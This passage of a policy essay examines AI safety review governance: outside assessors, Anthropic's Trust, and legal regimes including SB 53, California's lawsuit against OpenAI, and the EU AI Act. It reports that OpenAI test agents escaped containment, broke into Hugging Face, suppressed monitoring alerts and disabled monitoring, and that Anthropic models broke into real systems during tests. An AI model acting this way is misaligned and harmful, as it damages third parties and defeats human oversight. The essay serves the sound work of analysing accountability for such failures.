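Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging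 Face attack, so he knew such work first-hand, though he also had reason to resent the company. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argued that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. It also said that the work supports its commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

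Some limits on access are sensible. AI companies worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, and wider access gives an outsider more opportunity to steal a model's weights. But METR and Redwood dealt with much of this risk in the summer by working under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The lack of an industry standard is a weak excuse, because Altman's pledge supplied one. Unlike employees, the assessors can't read Slack or talk to staff without asking for permission. OpenAI has not yet kept the pledge, although the November agreements could be a first step towards it.

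Mowshowitz points out a gap that is more important for release reviews, which is that none of the four assessors is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo could find that every safeguard it tested worked well without learning that an executive had approved a launch before the Safety Advisory Group saw the evidence. Transluce comes closest, because it and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

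Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI's researchers, but the public should not count it as an independent judgement of OpenAI.

### The Trust's power to call in reviewers

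Anthropic has stricter written rules on who may review its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. A reviewer also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. These rules would require someone to ask about the interests of a company like Goodfire before it did a review, though they would not necessarily exclude it.

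Anthropic must seek an outside review on its own initiative only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusion. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed that threshold, so it would not have had to seek a review for that model however much it had redacted.

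The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill this gap by requesting an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, a power it gained in April. The reviewers it approves receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

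Anthropic had already shared material this freely. It provided unredacted drafts and other documents for METR (2025), an outside review of a pilot report on sabotage risk. The Trust can now insist on a review even when executives would prefer not to have one.

The power has limits. The Trust can ask for a private review, in which case the public may never see the findings. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust, which receive it only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. A model may therefore be in use for weeks before anyone outside the company comments. The Trust also has to know that something is wrong before it can usefully ask for help. Anthropic must brief it regularly on Risk Reports, but the quarterly updates on noncompliance go to the board. The RSP does not require the company to send the Trust a copy, though doing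 so would take almost no effort.

### Choosing the right judge

Finding out whether staff missed a step is mostly a matter of checking records. An internal auditor who reports to the board is well placed to do this, because the auditor is there all year and can look at everything. An outside compliance reviewer should then repeat some of the work, since the public can't tell a diligent internal auditor from one who is under management's influence. Neither needs to be an expert in machine learning, but both need one to consult. The executive who approved the release should supply evidence but not decide whether a step was missed.

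Judging whether the evidence was sound takes specialists who can examine the raw results and preferably rerun the tests. METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report is a good model. It accepted the report's conclusion but not the evidence for it. A compliance reviewer would probably have passed the report, because Anthropic had done its survey and the right people had approved the conclusion. A specialist asked only whether the model was safe might have passed it too. METR found the defect because it examined Anthropic's reasoning separately from the conclusion.

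Technical skill does not qualify anyone to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A specialist may be able to estimate that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but whether the benefits justify that risk depends on how much weight to give each and on who would be harmed. The chief executive knows the most about the model and can be held responsible for the decision, but also gains the most from a launch. A body with less to gain should therefore be able to overrule the chief executive, particularly after a material defect, when the people who approved the release are defending their own judgement.

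Anthropic already requires both the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. A second decision-maker is useful here because executives who fear falling behind will find that argument especially tempting. Anthropic could extend the rule to any release whose review turns out to have a material defect. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, which makes them better judges of this question than most. But Anthropic can change the policy that gives them this power with the board's approval, and it only has to consult the Trust first. The people who would be harmed by a bad decision also have no say in the decision.

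## What does the law require, and what follows a breach?

Elected officials can hold an AI company responsible for a careless safety review. For years they had little to enforce, because companies' safety frameworks were only promises. California changed this with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), California was the first state to set rules on safety, disclosure and incident reports for the most advanced models.

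SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk (DLA Piper, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It would therefore not normally cover a careless review of a chatbot's tone, such as OpenAI's in April 2025.

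### How SB 53 makes a policy binding

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the main part of the statute, reproduced on Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, and reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry out these steps, and how the company manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around human oversight.

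The company largely decides what the framework will require. It could lawfully let the chief executive approve every launch alone, as long as it published that arrangement and followed it. But if it publishes a rule that an advisory group will review the evidence before each launch, and the group gets the evidence a day late, the company has probably broken the law, and not just a promise as it would have before 2026. This is so even if the group would have approved the launch and the model never harms anyone.

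ZwillGen, another law firm, puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation. The amount depends on the violation's severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Unlike the court rules on harmless errors, SB 53 has no explicit exception for harmless defects. However, the attorney general can decline to sue over a trivial lapse, and a judge can set a small penalty.

The law also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. A system card can serve as the report. If SB 53 had been in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, Google would probably have breached it by publishing the model card three weeks later, whether or not its testing was sound. The label "experimental" would not clearly have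 exempted the release, since the law's exception is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

It is harder to tell which document the company has to follow. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it. Anthropic likewise published a separate compliance framework for the California law and described the RSP as its voluntary policy. Someone who finds that Anthropic departed from a step in the RSP must therefore check whether the compliance framework includes the same step, directly or by reference. The Midas Project relied on the duty to comply when it accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

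A company that departs from a purely voluntary policy can still end up breaching SB 53, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. If a company announces that it tested a model for biological risks as its policy requires, and the executive who approved the announcement knows that staff skipped the test, the announcement could be illegal even if the testing rule appeared only in a voluntary policy.

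The ban on false statements does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's inaccurate report that none of its 16 surveyed employees thought Claude Opus 4.6 met a threshold might qualify for this exception, since METR found no sign of strong pressure on the employees. The exception protects only statements, so a company that forgets a required test has still failed to comply with its framework, though the penalty should be smaller than for skipping the test deliberately.

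### Whistleblowers under SB 53

The attorney general will often need an employee's help to discover a missed step. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law protects "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. They can report substantial dangers to public safety, or violations of SB 53, to managers, the attorney general or federal regulators without retaliation. ZwillGen adds that a developer can't adopt a policy that stops them from reporting, openly or anonymously.

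A safety tester is probably covered, but a product engineer who notices that a test never ran may not be. California's general whistleblower law may still protect the engineer, because it covers employees who report suspected violations of any state law, and SB 53 made failing to follow the framework such a violation. That protection would have been doubtful when the framework was only a company policy.

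Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The quarterly requirement resembles Anthropic's existing promise of quarterly updates to its board, but Anthropic can't remove a legal requirement by amending the RSP.

If a covered employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Legislators could place a similar burden of proof on a company that skips a test.

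SB 53's penalty provision does not let officials order a company to delay a launch, repeat a test or withdraw a model. A company that skipped a test could pay the penalty and keep selling the model without ever running the test, unless the attorney general obtained an order under another law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53, but two general laws that long predate modern AI.

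California's suit against OpenAI relies on two laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes a public nuisance as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

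These laws may suit the case better than SB 53. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was an unreleased research model, and OpenAI could argue that it was evaluating the model, not using it "extensively", the term in SB 53. The break-in also caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so Bonta could in principle use it to sue over a breach of SB 53.

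Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in an environment they could escape, without proper oversight, and of ignoring or missing signs in the preceding weeks that they had got out. He says OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. He also alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

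The allegation about missed signs is well supported, since OpenAI itself reported that staff had seen the agents' message board in May and let the evaluation continue after an alert in June. A weaker allegation is Bonta's objection that OpenAI deliberately experiments without the protections used in its public models. Testers often have good reason to remove these protections, so doing so is a fault mainly if the company fails to contain and monitor the model in other ways.

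Breaking an internal policy is not automatically illegal under the Unfair Competition Law. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. If staff were not following the rules behind that assurance, the state can use that failure as evidence that the assurance was misleading. To win on this point, the state has to show that the statements were likely to deceive people, but it does not have to show that anyone relied on them and lost money.

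The number of incidents is also in dispute. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. But if the figures are right, outsiders relying on OpenAI's public disclosures would have known of only about a third of the cases.

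Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before he sued. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his complaint that the company had sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. Seven weeks is a short time to produce every relevant record from months of research, but it seems long enough to produce a basic list of the incidents, since OpenAI had already counted them.

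### What the state wants from OpenAI

Bonta wants binding orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance, meaning remove the danger to the public. He also wants restitution of money the company improperly obtained, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted every customer who received a misleading assurance. Even so, court orders are probably more important than penalties for future reviews, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it contains, monitors and approves its tests. The judge would then have to decide which safeguards are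 adequate, and AI companies are still working that out.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with the attorney general's office.

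OpenAI's disclosures deserve some credit, and much of what the public knows about the break-in comes from them. They may also have helped the state. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October finding that agents used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If courts impose harsher penalties because of such admissions, other companies may publish less. A judge could avoid this by reducing the penalty when a company discloses promptly, without excusing the defect.

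The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's own safeguards were adequate. Four nonprofits have filed a wider lawsuit under the Unfair Competition Law, accusing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of developing systems that the companies can't reliably control (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice.

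Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to use adequate safeguards, which implies that a more careful company could do this research lawfully. The nonprofits contend that no reliable method of control exists. If they are right, internal reviews would do little to help, because a company could follow every step of its framework and still have no good basis for going ahead.

As of late November, no court had ruled on the state's claims. IBTimes UK says the case is still at the allegation stage, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports only that Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter the Sunday after he sued.

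### The decision to accept risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates the decision to release a model more directly. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. A provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

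The Code's chapter on safety and security requires a company to set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, with a safety margin, and to explain why they are appropriate. The company can go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, then assess the risks again. SB 53, by contrast, leaves the company to decide what to do after a bad result.

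The company records its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company made the decision. An executive who approved a launch before the advisers had seen the evidence would have to either leave that out of the account or admit it to the AI Office.

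The AI Office should normally get the report by the time the model goes on the market. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. This is sensible because it lets staff finish the supporting documents after launch but still requires them to work out before launch why the risk is acceptable.

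Fifteen business days is three weeks, about as long as the public waited for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. But the Model Report goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary. A report that satisfies the Code may therefore do little to help an outside expert check the decision.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, interview people and evaluate a model itself or with the help of independent experts. It can require safeguards if its evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not approve models before release, so it will usually learn of a defect after the public has access.

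The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for a negligent breach as well as an intentional one, and does not have to show that the model harmed anyone. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a report filed three days late should not lead to a fine close to the maximum.

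A company that missed one of the Code's steps would not automatically be in breach of the Act, because it could argue that it met the underlying legal duty in another way. That argument would be plausible if staff had replaced one biological test with a better one, but not if they had skipped biological testing altogether. The Act also focuses on models that companies put on the European market, so it offers less protection against a research model that never leaves the laboratory.

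### Audits and repeat offenders

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The legislature's original bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition. The final law regulates whether a company follows its process more than whether it reaches the right decision.

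Unlike California, New York allows a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation, compared with $1 million for a first. The higher penalty suits internal reviews because a company may miss a step once by accident, but if it misses the same step at the next launch, it has failed to fix a problem it should have known about. New York also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally gives them 15 days.

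Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, so someone will have to look for missed steps even if no employee reports one. The audits will still come late for many launches. If a defect is equally likely to arise at any time, the next audit will begin about six months later on average.

The answers for a company that finds a defect in its review are as follows:

| Law | Is a process defect alone a breach? | Is proof of harm necessary? | Can authorities order delay, re-review or withdrawal? |
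|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, if the company failed to follow its published framework | No | Not under its penalty provision |
| California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law | Not automatically, but it can help to prove a misleading statement or an unsafe practice | The state need not prove that anyone lost money; a nuisance claim needs a substantial interference with the public's rights or a threat of one | A court can order changes, which could include any of these |
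| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Yes, if the company failed to meet a duty in the Act | No | The Commission can evaluate the model itself and require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, if the company failed to follow its published framework | No | It relies mainly on penalties |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Missing the audit would be | Not for a missed audit | An audit can expose a defect but doesn't stop a release |

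American laws mostly make it easy to prove a breach but hard to get a remedy that protects users. California can penalise a company for skipping a biological weapons test even if no one has been hurt, but SB 53 gives the state no quick way to get the test done. The law would be modestly better if the attorney general could ask a court to order the missing test and restrict access to the model until staff finish it.

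One good reason not to make liability depend on harm is that a company might be unable to pay for the damage. A lawsuit afterwards would then neither compensate the victims fully nor deter the company enough. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic as telling prospective investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Do penalties lead to vaguer policies?

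SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own rules, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. A prosecutor could easily prove that a model exceeded a numerical limit, such as the one xAI set on lying, but would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI's safeguards did not "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

Anthropic's October 2024 disclosure of its four lapses illustrates the same problem. If a similar disclosure today concerned rules in its legal framework, and a court treated each lapse as a separate violation, Anthropic could face penalties of up to $4 million for defects that it had reported itself and considered minor. It would be unlikely to pay that much for a test that was three days late. Still, its lawyers might advise it to remove the deadline from the framework, or to describe the next lapse less candidly.

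The timing of some policy changes fits this worry. Anthropic replaced many of its if-then commitments less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI promised to clarify the clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in a way that would narrow its duty. Both companies also now keep the documents they wrote for the law separate from their older policies, which may let them make stricter promises where a breach is less likely to be penalized.

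But companies were weakening their policies before they faced these penalties. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval and dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024, almost a year before California's governor signed SB 53. The OpenAI framework that Coggins and colleagues criticised for guaranteeing no mitigation practices dates from April 2025. Another reason Anthropic gave for its 2026 rewrite was that a single company might be unable to achieve the protections it had promised. Competition and the difficulty of keeping the promises can therefore explain much of the change, and there is no good evidence yet of how much the law contributed.

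SB 53's small penalties are another reason for doubt. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, or less than a day's sales. A company is unlikely to redesign its safety policy just to avoid it. The company may care more about the publicity, or about private plaintiffs using an official finding against it. European fines, by contrast, are large enough to influence how lawyers write a policy.

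The law can also limit how vague a company's framework is. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics can at least see any weakening. The EU's Code goes further by generally asking for measurable risk tiers, including one that the model has not reached. A company that replaced its thresholds with a promise to act responsibly would have trouble showing that it met this standard, so the Code removes much of the advantage of a vague promise, provided the AI Office is willing to reject one.

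Bonta's nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. A company that endangers the public by running an unsafe test can't defend itself by deleting the relevant sentence from its policy. A clear policy that staff follow could help the company in court, as evidence that it took reasonable care.

Legislators who want precise policies should therefore set minimum requirements for those policies and reserve the largest penalties for concealment, repeated lapses and defects that expose people to serious danger. They could also promise not to penalise a company for a defect that it reports promptly, corrects and shows to be harmless.
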